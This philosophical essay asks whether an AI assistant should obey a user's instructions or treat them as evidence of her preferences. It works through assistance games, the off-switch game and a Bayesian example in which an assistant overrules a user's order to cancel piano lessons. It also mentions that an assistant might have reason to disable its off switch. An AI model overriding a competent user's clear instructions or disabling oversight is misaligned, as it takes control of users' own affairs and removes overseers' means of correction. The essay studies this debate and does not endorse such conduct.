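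Darwall uses the term "second-personal reasons" for reasons that rest on one person's authority to make a claim on another. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. If you wince, he may move because he sees that you are in pain and pain is bad, which doesn't depend on your authority. If you tell him to get off, you are claiming that he has no right to stand there and that he answers to you if he stays. Darwall's book *The Second Person Standpoint* uses the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. A private who ignores a valid order in some sense wrongs the sergeant, as well as making a mistake about what would be best.

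If Mara had only grumbled within earshot that she was sick of the piano, her assistant would have learned something about her, but it would have had no right to cancel anything. Telling it to cancel gives her grounds for complaint if it doesn't.

It is less clear that anyone can make such a demand of an assistant. *Theoretical Anarchism* quotes Darwall's definition, which makes these reasons depend on "presupposed authority and accountability relations between persons". An AI assistant may not be a person, and Mara probably can't hold a program to account as the sergeant holds the private. A defender of the command view can reply that she can hold the company to account. If the company offered her an assistant that acts on her instructions but built one that overrules her, she has a complaint against the company. On this reading, the company owes her the assistant's obedience.

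### Three ways of giving a reason

Like the grumble, an instruction is evidence about Mara, but it can also give the assistant reasons in other ways. David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) begins with the example of a small favour. He is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you, so you have no reason to read it. Then he asks you to have a look, and his request gives you a reason.

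*Reason-Giving and the Law* contrasts asking someone to read a draft with two other ways of giving a reason. In the first, Enoch is about to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him, and you point out that the scene would be bad for the department. You have shown Enoch a reason that already existed, which he calls purely epistemic reason-giving. In the second, your grocer raises the price of milk, which gives you a reason to buy less. She has changed the facts, and the change triggers a reason to save money that you already had. Asking someone to read a draft seems to do more than either, so Enoch calls it robust reason-giving.

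Enoch explains the difference by the speaker's intentions. The grocer can give you a reason without meaning to. Someone who makes a request intends to give a reason, intends the hearer to recognize this, and intends the reason to depend on that recognition. Suppose Enoch asks you to read his paper. You don't care about him or the paper, but the head of your department overheard him and you want to keep her happy, so you read it. You have done what he asked, but his request hasn't worked as he intended. A threat, by contrast, works exactly as intended even if you treat "do this or I'll kill you" purely as information about what will happen.

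Mara's instruction can give her assistant reasons in all three ways. It is evidence that she wants to stop. It also changes the facts. She may now plan to see a friend during her next lesson time and would be angry to learn that the teacher was expecting her, so cancelling is now better for her than it was that morning. Carl's refusal of the feeding tube mattered to his surrogate in the same way.

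Finally, Mara intends her instruction to be the assistant's reason for cancelling. According to the command view, by giving the instruction she gives the assistant a reason that settles the matter. If it cancels only to keep her in a good mood, it is like the colleague who read the paper to please the head of department.

A person who gives an order may intend it to create a reason to comply and still fail. Enoch borrows an example in which a brutal dictator's son "orders" you to do something. The boy has no authority, even by his father's rules, but his father will hurt innocent people if you disobey. You have a reason to comply, as the boy intended, but it comes entirely from the danger to others.

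Enoch argues that a request or command can robustly give you a reason only if you already have a reason to do what that person asks, within limits and in a certain context. Otherwise it would be mysterious why asking you to read the draft gives you a reason while announcing that the draft is "really cool" does not. He considers the view that someone's having spoken could itself be the reason, as some believers think of God's commands, but finds this implausible for ordinary people. He concludes that robust reason-giving is a special kind of triggering, in which the change in the facts is that someone has communicated this sort of intention.

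So the command view needs to explain why the assistant already had a reason to do as Mara says. Joseph Raz's influential theory of authority gives an answer that would undermine the command view. As Mossé summarizes it in *How Requests Create Reasons*, a command creates a duty when obeying it makes the person commanded more responsive to reasons that already apply to her. If the assistant's underlying reason is to do what is good for Mara, her commands bind it only while obeying them is the better way to do that, so a perceptive enough assistant would no longer be bound by them. Darwall's account avoids this problem because it doesn't make the daughter's authority over her dinner depend on her knowing more about nutrition than her parents.

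But Mara's right over her own life doesn't by itself give her authority over an assistant. It means that nobody may keep her at the piano for her own good, but it doesn't oblige a neighbour to phone the teacher for her. The assistant has to make that call because handling her appointments is its job. In *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, Lewis (2018) traces an employer's authority over an employee to an explicit contract and a restaurant customer's to an implicit one. Mara is rather like the customer, whose waiter may not replace her order with a salad because he thinks it is healthier.

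### Orders that include "please"

Mara might have said "please cancel my lessons". A friend asked this way would normally be free to decline. If an assistant is equally free, the command view is wrong about much of what people say to assistants.

Lewis defines a request as an attempt to create and communicate a reason that does not oblige the hearer. A command creates an obligation, while a demand, as he uses the word, holds someone to an obligation she already has. He admits that everyday speech is looser. Bronwen, a kind-hearted bus mechanic, says to her apprentice Mair, "Please would you change the oils?" Most people would call this a request, but if Mair simply chose not to change them, she would have badly misunderstood the situation. Mossé gives a similar example of a surgeon who says, "Give me a scalpel, please."

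In both cases, the relationship between speaker and hearer makes the words a command, however polite they are. If Mara asks a friend to phone her teacher, the friend can answer that she hates phone calls. The assistant has no comparable excuse, so "please cancel my lessons" is an order, just as the surgeon's words are. Lewis's account of why requests work supports this. He thinks a request gives a reason only when the hearer values the person asking in a way nobody could demand, such as affection or admiration. It would be odd if cancelling Mara's lessons depended on whether her assistant was fond of her. She can still give it discretion, for example by saying "do whatever you think best about the piano".

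*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the wording of a rule from "must" through "should" and "recommend" to a merely informational version. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied almost every time regardless of the wording, but compliance by Grok and DeepSeek fell sharply with anything weaker than an imperative. The experiments tested rules, and models may respond differently to a user's polite instructions, but a model that behaves like Grok or DeepSeek might treat those instructions as optional.

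Some philosophers doubt that genuine requests are so easy to refuse. Lewis reports that Geoffrey Cupit thinks requests create obligations, grounded in the recipient's commitments. Pruss (2025), in *Requests and obligations*, argues that a request creates an obligation when the other reasons for an action were already nearly conclusive. Mossé gives the example of a stranger lost in the subway. You needn't help every lost stranger, and you can always tell yourself you will help the next one. But once this stranger asks you for directions, you need a reason for refusing her in particular.

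Even if Mara's words were only a request, the assistant wouldn't be justified in keeping the lessons for her own good. Lewis describes Sioned, who is running for office and asks her friend Ffion to manage the campaign. Ffion may refuse because the work would be stressful and take her away from her family. Her freedom to refuse protects her own time and attachments, and as far as anyone knows the assistant has nothing like these to protect. If it refuses because the piano is good for Mara, it is like the friend who won't help with the shelves because the other man ought to learn carpentry.

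Weltman (2023) raises a more radical challenge in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, denying that asking creates any new reason. When someone asks for the salt, you learn that she wants it. Her wanting it was already a reason to pass it, and you would have had the same reason had you found out another way. This is very close to the evidence view.

Weltman concedes that almost nobody likes this account, but he supports it with an argument from insincere requests. Suppose someone pays him five dollars to ask Val for a book, and he asks only to get the money. He lacks the intentions that Enoch requires, but Val, who doesn't know about the payment, still seems to have a reason to give him the book. So perhaps even sincere requests give us reasons because of the information they appear to convey.

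The case of Sioned and Ffion suggests the opposite. Ffion, like everyone else, knows that her friend Sioned wants her help, but she hasn't offered because helping would be a burden on her. When Sioned finally asks, Ffion learns nothing new about what Sioned wants, yet the request still seems to matter. A defender of Weltman could answer that Ffion has learned that Sioned wants her help enough to swallow her pride.

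Suppose Mara's assistant is almost certain, and correct, that she would be happy to give up the piano. It still shouldn't cancel her lessons until she tells it to. Once she does, it should cancel them, even though the instruction barely changes its estimate of what she wants. The view that instructions are evidence of preferences can explain the wait by saying that more evidence is usually worth having. But that explanation weakens as the assistant becomes more certain, while the objection to cancelling unasked seems to stay about as strong.

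Even if Weltman is right about a dinner guest who asks for the salt, his account may not extend to orders. Someone who gives an order claims authority over the hearer, and the guest has no authority over the person next to her.

### What an instruction rules out

On the command view, Mara's instruction means the assistant can't overrule her for her own good. So it can't keep the lessons or hold the message for a few days in the hope that she will calm down.

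The assistant can still consider her good when deciding how to carry out the instruction. She told it to end the lessons but not how, so it can look for the cheapest way. Her instruction also doesn't override other people's claims. Her authority over her own affairs wouldn't cover an instruction to cancel her nephew's lessons, which his parents arrange and pay for. The assistant may also have limits set by its developer, and it can decline because of them without judging what is good for her.

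The command view also allows advice. The assistant can remind Mara about the wedding, warn her that the teacher has a waiting list, and ask whether she is sure. Forbidding this would leave her less informed without making her freer. But Darwall's broccoli example suggests a limit, since he objects even to urging the daughter once she has protested. One reminder gives Mara something to think about, but if the assistant repeats it four times in an evening, she gets her way only if she can keep resisting.

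### Interpreting an instruction and replacing it

No instruction contains everything needed to carry it out. "Cancel my lessons" doesn't specify how much notice to give or what to tell the teacher. The assistant has to fill the gaps with what it knows about Mara. A critic can therefore say that obeying an instruction already means inferring preferences, and that the command view stops the inference at an arbitrary point.

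A similar problem arises in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, often does not spell out the agent's full authority. The law therefore recognizes implied authority to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. An estate agent whose client wants to sell her house can presumably arrange viewings without asking about each one, but he can't abandon the sale because he thinks she would be happier staying.

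Agents also have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the principal's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* presents this duty mainly as a way to stop agents from benefiting themselves and to cover the many things a principal can't state in advance. It doesn't follow that an agent may go against something Mara did state, even if overruling her might benefit her, so the duty doesn't by itself support the evidence view.

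Mara's remarks about the piano can be evidence of what she meant by her instruction, what she wants, and what she would want if she were calmer or better informed. Under the command view, the assistant can use them to work out what she meant, and if it does so honestly, it will accept correction. For example, if it thought she meant only the lessons during her holiday and she replies that she meant all of them, it will drop that interpretation. But it could keep an estimate of what she would want on reflection despite any number of such replies, because she might be mistaken about that. If it keeps acting on this estimate after she has corrected the assistant, it is replacing her instruction with the estimate.

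Suppose that Mara also takes Spanish lessons, which she has often complained about, and says only "cancel my lessons". Her fondness for the piano makes it more likely that she means the Spanish ones. The assistant can use her preferences here because people usually give instructions that fit what they want. It should probably still ask, since asking takes a few seconds and she could lose a teacher if it guesses wrong. But it can't use her fondness to make a clear instruction ambiguous. If she had said "all my piano lessons, for good", her past remarks would not be evidence that she meant something else.

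Mistakes of fact are harder, though some are only slips of description. If Mara says to cancel Tuesday's lesson, and her only lesson this week is on Wednesday, the assistant can be fairly confident she means that one. But suppose she says she is quitting because the teacher has raised his price to £60, and his last email shows that this is the price of a double lesson. Her instruction is clear, but her reason for it is false. The assistant should tell her before it sends the cancellation. This short delay is like stopping the man at the rotten bridge to warn him. If she says to cancel anyway, the assistant should cancel.

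It is less clear what the assistant should do if it can't reach Mara, perhaps because she is on a plane, and the teacher will bill her for the next term at midnight. Because she gave the price as her reason, the assistant could plausibly treat it as a condition of the order. That is much less plausible if she gave no reason and the assistant inferred one. The more of her thinking it has to infer, the closer it comes to acting on what she would want if she were better informed, and there is no sharp boundary between doing that and following her order. It could at least choose the option she can most easily undo when she lands.

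Finally, some matters come up that Mara never considered. The assistant sends the cancellation, and the teacher replies that he will hold her place free of charge for a month if he hears back that night. Mara is still on the plane and has given no instruction about such an offer, so the assistant has to go by its estimate of what she would want, which overrules none of her instructions.

When the assistant cannot phone Mara, what she would say if asked may differ from what she would say if she were wiser. A defender of the command view should prefer the answer she would actually give, because it is the closest available substitute for an instruction. If Mara would say "I told you, I'm finished with the piano", the assistant should let the offer lapse, even if it is sure that she will regret it by Friday.

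The critic is therefore right that obedience involves inference, sometimes about preferences. But the command view is compatible with this, as long as the assistant doesn't use its inferences to override a clear instruction.

### When to ask

If the assistant is unsure what Mara meant, it can often ask her, but language models are not reliably good at this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models often commit to one reading of an incomplete query and give a confidently wrong answer. Prompting alone didn't fix the problem in the paper's experiments. The models either asked for clarification every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

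The training method uses two rewards. The first compares the probability a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's reply, so a clarifying question receives a higher reward if the reply was informative. The second rewards or penalizes the decision to ask, depending on whether the query was ambiguous.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests with similar results. ClarifyMT-Bench found that ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and that the problem grew worse as conversations went on. Noisy-ToolBench found that if an instruction to use a tool lacked details, agents tended to invent them when they should have asked. An assistant with access to Mara's mail could do real damage by inventing details.

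Asking too often is also a fault. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a benchmark that penalizes both asking unnecessary questions and failing to consult a person when necessary. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 test set. Across both vague and complete instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Other methods that asked at similar rates could differ substantially in accuracy, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure of an assistant's judgment.

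Other researchers try to infer what the speaker wants. As the title suggests, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses inverse planning, which works backwards from what a person does or says to the goals that would explain it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses training agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which makes them more likely to seek clarification. Assistance games rely on the same uncertainty, so an assistant built on either view might ask Mara whether she is sure. If she says yes, her answer settles the matter on the command view but is only more evidence on the evidence view.

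These tests don't reveal which view an assistant follows, because they measure whether it notices that something is missing, and nothing is missing once Mara has confirmed her instruction.

### Obedience as a safety measure

Obedience is easier to specify and check than service to a person's values, which is a reason to want obedient assistants even for someone who rejects everything Darwall says about authority. A log can show that Mara told the assistant at nine o'clock to cancel and that the message went out a minute later. If the assistant instead serves her idealized preferences, an auditor who finds no message has to work out whether it understood her well or malfunctioned. An assistant with a subtly wrong idea of what is good for people could leave the same record as one that knows Mara better than she knows herself.

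*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) gives this argument some support. It tests agents that negotiate on a person's behalf, and it turns five duties from agency law into events that researchers can check in a log. Obedience means taking binding steps only within the authority the person has granted, and asking before going further. Loyalty means never committing the person to terms worse than her current limit, and researchers can check it because that limit is definite. There is no such limit for how much piano Mara should have in her life, so it is harder to verify whether an assistant has served her interests there.

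Obedience is also hard to specify, because the assistant has to follow instructions as the user meant them. *CLEAT*'s agent was the most accurate of the methods compared, but about one time in six it still misjudged whether to ask.

The usual reply to the safety argument is that obedient systems also carry out bad orders. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts how people did so in Stanley Milgram's experiment, where volunteers followed orders to give someone what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Although the experimenter had no special power to enforce his commands, 26 volunteers (65%) continued to 450 volts. Many showed signs of extreme tension. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) treats a similar disposition in language models as a form of gullibility. Its obedience scale runs from a risky end, treating instructions as a sufficient reason to act, to a safe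 end, acting from one's own judgment.

The command view also treats instructions as a sufficient reason to act, but only in a competent user's own affairs. Milgram's volunteers believed they were hurting someone else, so the view doesn't support obedience in their case. This limit weakens the safety argument, though, because the assistant has to judge whom an action will affect and how badly, and auditors must also check those judgments.

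An assistant also has to know whose orders to follow. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, compliance with a rule fell sharply when a manager claimed to authorize an exemption. If an assistant obeys anyone who sounds entitled to give orders, a stranger could also cancel Mara's lessons by sending a confident email.

Proponents of the command view accept that assistants will still carry out mistaken orders about users' own affairs. If Mara quits and regrets it, her assistant will have helped her quit. How much this weakens the safety case for obedience depends on how often users make such mistakes and how often assistants would make worse ones by overruling them. Darwall's argument doesn't depend on either frequency. Someone who favours obedience only because it is easy to check would have to reconsider if auditors became good at checking estimates of what people want. Such a person would also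 have no objection to an assistant that weighs Mara's instruction as evidence, as long as it always does what she tells it to do.

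## The case for treating instructions as evidence

The case for the evidence view starts from the fact that an obedient assistant would carry out mistaken orders. People misspeak, lack facts that the assistant may have, and give orders in passing moods. A friend who cared about someone wouldn't think he had helped her just by doing what she said if she still didn't get what she was after. Defenders of the evidence view want an assistant to help as this friend would.

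Treating instructions as evidence has some advantages over treating them as commands, even without a formal version of the view. When the teacher's offer arrived while Mara was on the plane, an obedient assistant had to switch from following orders to estimating her wishes. An assistant that treats instructions as evidence doesn't have to switch, because it estimates her wishes from the start. The evidence view also doesn't require anyone to decide exactly where competence begins, since a confused person's instruction reveals less about what she wants and therefore counts for less.

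### The diamond in the other box

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what a superintelligent machine should aim at, begins with an example of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks you for box A. You know that it is in box B. If you give him box A, you follow his instruction, but he doesn't get the diamond.

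Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He gives several reasons why handing Fred box A doesn't help. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only as a guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

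These explanations all favour box B, but they can support different choices in other cases. By Friday, Mara may regret quitting the piano even though she had no facts wrong when she gave the order. She may also have chosen to stop for its own sake, not because she guessed it would get her something else. Fred's case is so persuasive partly because his instruction was only a means to a goal he still has.

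It is also persuasive because you can easily avoid the problem by telling Fred where the diamond is. Yudkowsky lists this as one option, along with letting Fred look inside, giving him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. A defender of the command view would also tell him. The two views disagree only if you can't reach Fred, or if he listens and still asks for box A.

Yudkowsky sorts Fred's volitions by distance for the case where Fred listens. A short-distance volition is one Fred would readily accept if you explained it. He would accept a medium-distance volition only after extended education and argument, and he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful human should not go beyond the point where a friend would readily agree. He writes that "that settles it" if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

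This looks like the command view, but the reasons are different. Yudkowsky says people are too unreliable at working out what others would want, and too inclined to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. Both are faults in the helper, so if they are the only reasons to obey Fred, an assistant that predicted people well and had no urge to meddle would have less reason to obey him. Yudkowsky accepts something like this about genies. He doesn't think a genie would help Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous, then granted it once Fred told it to stop arguing. The wish in his example is deadly, though, so the example gives much weaker support for disobeying an order to cancel some piano lessons.

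### Assistance games

In AI research, the evidence view became prominent as a way to make machines easier to correct. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that people can rarely specify an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will try to stop anyone from interfering with it. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

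*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea a mathematical form that researchers now call the assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from someone's behavior which rewards she seems to be pursuing. A robot that learns those rewards should help her pursue them rather than adopt them as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to help her get coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

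An assistance game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and the paper defines it by a list of components:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and what both players do. Θ is the set of preferences the human might have, and θ stands for the ones she does have. The reward function, also written R, says how good each combination of state and actions is for a person with preferences θ. P₀ is the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The human knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both receive the same reward. The best they can do together is to choose their actions so as to maximize

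E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

which is the expected sum of all rewards, with the reward at each step t discounted by γᵗ.

In this example, Mara's actions include telling the assistant to cancel, and the assistant's actions include sending the message. Her preferences θ cover how much she values music, money, free evenings and playing at her sister's wedding.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she worked alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples may conclude that she strongly prefers staples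 and make 90, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, which are worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own two items but gains about 4 from what the robot makes.

In this model, a person therefore gives an instruction partly because of what the robot will learn from it. How much the robot should read into her behaviour depends on whether she is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes the robot can make. It can assume that the human is simply pursuing her goal when she is trying to teach it, or assume that she is teaching when she is simply pursuing her goal. The paper proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, the pair does better when the robot overlooks teaching than when it sees teaching that isn't there. So an assistant that treats every stray remark Mara makes about the piano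 as a deliberate lesson in her preferences is making the worse mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. They use this result to simplify the computation, but it also shows how their model differs from the command view. Mara's order affects what the assistant should do only by changing its belief about her or by changing the world. If a sigh at breakfast changed both in the same way, the assistant should respond as it would to the order. On the command view, an order gives the assistant something more than the information it could get from a sigh. The basic game doesn't include this difference, although a designer could add one by including a value for being obeyed in the reward.

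### Mara's instruction by Bayes' rule

Suppose that, before Mara speaks, the assistant puts the probability that she would keep the lessons on reflection at 0.8. It also has a view about how reliable her orders are. If she would cancel on reflection, she says "cancel" on an evening like this with probability 0.9. If she would keep the lessons, she says it with probability 0.2, because bad lessons make her cross. When she does say "cancel", Bayes' rule gives the probability that she would cancel on reflection:

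(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the assistant should do whatever is more likely to be right, so it cancels.

Suppose instead that it began with a probability of 0.9 that she would keep the lessons, perhaps because she had praised the piano a few more times that month. The same instruction then gives 0.09 / 0.27, or about 0.33, and the assistant overrules her. It switches from following her order to overruling it at a prior of 9/11, or about 0.82, where the two explanations of the order are equally likely. Mara has the same right to decide whether the prior is 0.8 or 0.9, and she cannot know which side of that threshold her assistant is on.

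Asking whether she is sure may not help her. She is 4.5 times as likely to give the instruction if she would cancel on reflection as if she would keep the lessons. If her "yes" were new evidence of the same strength, it would raise the probability that she would cancel on reflection from 0.33 to about 0.69, and the assistant would comply. But she was also sure the last two times. Suppose people who have just told an assistant to cancel say yes 95% of the time if they would cancel on reflection, and 90% of the time if they wouldn't. Her confirmation then raises the probability only from 0.333 to about 0.345, and she could confirm several more times without changing the assistant's decision.

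A defender of the evidence view can reply that these numbers make Mara unusually unreliable. For most instructions, the chance of giving them by mistake is tiny. If Mara would say "cancel" only 1% of the time when she would keep the lessons on reflection, the assistant would comply unless its prior for keeping them was above about 0.99. People rarely regret asking for a taxi to the station, so the assistant would simply order one. It would overrule people only when their instructions are poor evidence of what they want and its other evidence is strong, which is roughly when a caring friend would hesitate too.

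The stakes matter as well. If wrongly cancelling were twice as bad as wrongly keeping the lessons, because the teacher has a long waiting list, the assistant would need to be at least two-thirds sure that cancelling was right. Even the 0.53 reached with the lower prior would not be enough. An assistant that also tries to avoid mistakes Mara can't undo will often choose something in between, such as pausing the lessons. This is sensible if the aim is to serve her preferences, but she asked the assistant to cancel.

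### When inference does better than obedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how much people lose if their robots always obey. In their model, only the human knows her preferences. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either does it or does something else. An action's value to her is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much she cares about it.

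Her orders are noisily rational, meaning she gives each possible order with a probability proportional to exp(value/β). She almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and her orders are nearly random when β is very large. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

The paper compares a robot that obeys every order with robots that infer a human's preferences from all her orders so far and choose the best action by that estimate. It defines the autonomy advantage as the extra reward a robot obtains compared with following each order. The best possible robot never has a negative advantage on average, because obeying every order is one of the strategies open to it. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. A robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. If its estimate converges on the human's true preferences, it ends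 up following her orders only when they are the best ones she could have given.

The simulations used β = 2 and ten actions with ten features each. The features and the human's preferences were random draws from a normal distribution. The robot acted on the preferences that made her past orders most probable. As it saw more orders, it became less obedient, and its advantage over blind obedience grew towards the maximum. Milli and colleagues also varied β from 1 to 10 and ran the simulations for up to 500 steps. When the human was more erratic, disobedience eventually brought a larger benefit, but the benefit took longer to appear because erratic orders are worse evidence.

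All this assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Suppose Mara's assistant tracks her enjoyment, her budget and the wedding, but cannot represent that her teacher makes her uncomfortable. Her order to cancel will look like a mistake, and the assistant will become more confident in overruling her as it collects more evidence about everything else.

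The paper proposes a partial safeguard. A robot that picks the preferences under which a person's orders are most probable should follow the first order it receives, as long as some possible preferences would make that order best. It can therefore obey for a trial period and check, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if that order had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

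Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their results support the second recommendation better than the first, because disobedience has an advantage when simulated people make random errors around preferences that the robot can represent. Real people's errors come in patterns. For example, any bad orders Mara gives probably follow bad lessons. The paper acknowledges that humans are not truly noisily rational.

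### What deference is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a robot has a reason to let a human stop it. The robot has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which is worth U to her, though the robot doesn't know U exactly. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

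Suppose she is rational, in the sense that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. If the robot waits, she gets U whenever the action is good for her and 0 whenever it is bad, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. If the robot decides alone, it can only choose between acting and doing nothing on the basis of its average estimate, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring to her is the difference:

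Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because she removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Free information can't make a decision worse on average for the same reason. The robot respects the switch without needing a special rule, because its objective is to do what is good for her and it expects her to press the switch only when that is good for her.

Suppose Mara's assistant is considering booking her a summer piano course. The course is worth 10 to her if she would like it and −10 if she wouldn't. The table compares booking it straight away with asking her first. In the last two columns, she gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether or not she would like the course.

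| Probability that she would like it | Book without asking | Ask, if she never errs | Value of deference | Ask, if she errs one time in five | Value of deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 7 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 7.9 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | −2 |

If Mara never makes mistakes, asking her is always at least as good as not asking, but the benefit shrinks to zero as the assistant becomes certain. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant should stop asking once it is more than 80% confident, because it can then predict better than she can whether she would like the course. This holds even for an assistant without any goal of controlling her.

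A fixed error rate is cruder than the model in the paper, where people err less often when more is at stake, but in both, the incentive to defer grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. If the robot is certain what she wants, it should wait for her only if she is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and a toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing so, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible.

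Most people would agree about the toddler, and the evidence view explains it well. But the same explanation applies to an adult who is merely wrong more often than her assistant, because the model has no separate category for people who are entitled to be wrong.

A designer might try to keep the assistant deferential by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The paper shows that the robot then makes worse choices, and that this problem grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. The paper also acknowledges that its game is limited, because the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources, such as Mara's assistant with its two years of her mail, might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere, and then decide.

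Russell's hope that uncertainty will keep machines deferential therefore depends on their staying uncertain. On this theory, an assistant that keeps learning about Mara should defer to her less and less about the things it has learned. Defenders can answer that people keep changing and facing new choices, so a well-calibrated assistant will never be certain about much. That is plausible for large decisions, but less so for the fifth time Mara talks of quitting after a bad lesson.

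### From small games to larger ones

These founding papers used games small enough to analyse on paper or simulate with little computation, and for some years work on assistance games considered only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a human player build structures in Minecraft. Only the human can see the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from her actions.

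The paper's new training method produced better assistants than a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In that comparison, a model trained to imitate people played the human, and the assistants helped build structures that had not appeared in training. The new assistant did about 27% of the building, while the human model took about 158 actions. This weakens the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy examples. But unlike in Mara's piano lessons, the player in Minecraft knows exactly what she wants to build, her goal doesn't change halfway through, and anyone can check how much of it is finished.

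Developers have mostly built general-purpose assistants differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters usually judge how well an answer meets some standard, such as whether it follows the instructions, rather than reporting what they themselves want as users. This training may teach a model what counts as a good answer, but it doesn't make the model start out uncertain about Mara's preferences and learn them from what she does.

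### Whether there is a preference to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences are the right target. The basic assistance game assumes that the human has a fixed θ and that the robot's task is to discover it. They argue instead that people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they need them. If so, Mara may have had no preference between the piano and free evenings until she had to choose, and the assistant may have had no hidden preference to discover.

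Some of Mara's preferences may also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedoms. The options are good and bad in such different ways that she may neither prefer one nor regard them as equal. A single number for each option can't represent this. If Mara's choice is similar, Bayes' rule gave a precise probability, 0.53, to a preference that may be indeterminate.

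Even if she does have a settled preference, many others would fit her behaviour too, and allowing for mistakes makes it harder to tell which one she has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. By that reasoning, Mara's two years of regular attendance would be consistent with her hating the piano.

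The paper offers an answer to this last problem in resource rationality, the idea that people's mistakes come from making reasonable use of limited time and attention. An assistant that assumed this could learn from failed plans as well as successful ones, and would give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. It would have a principled reason to discount an order that Mara gave in a temper, but also to take the order very seriously if she had been thinking about it for a month and the bad lesson only prompted her to say it.

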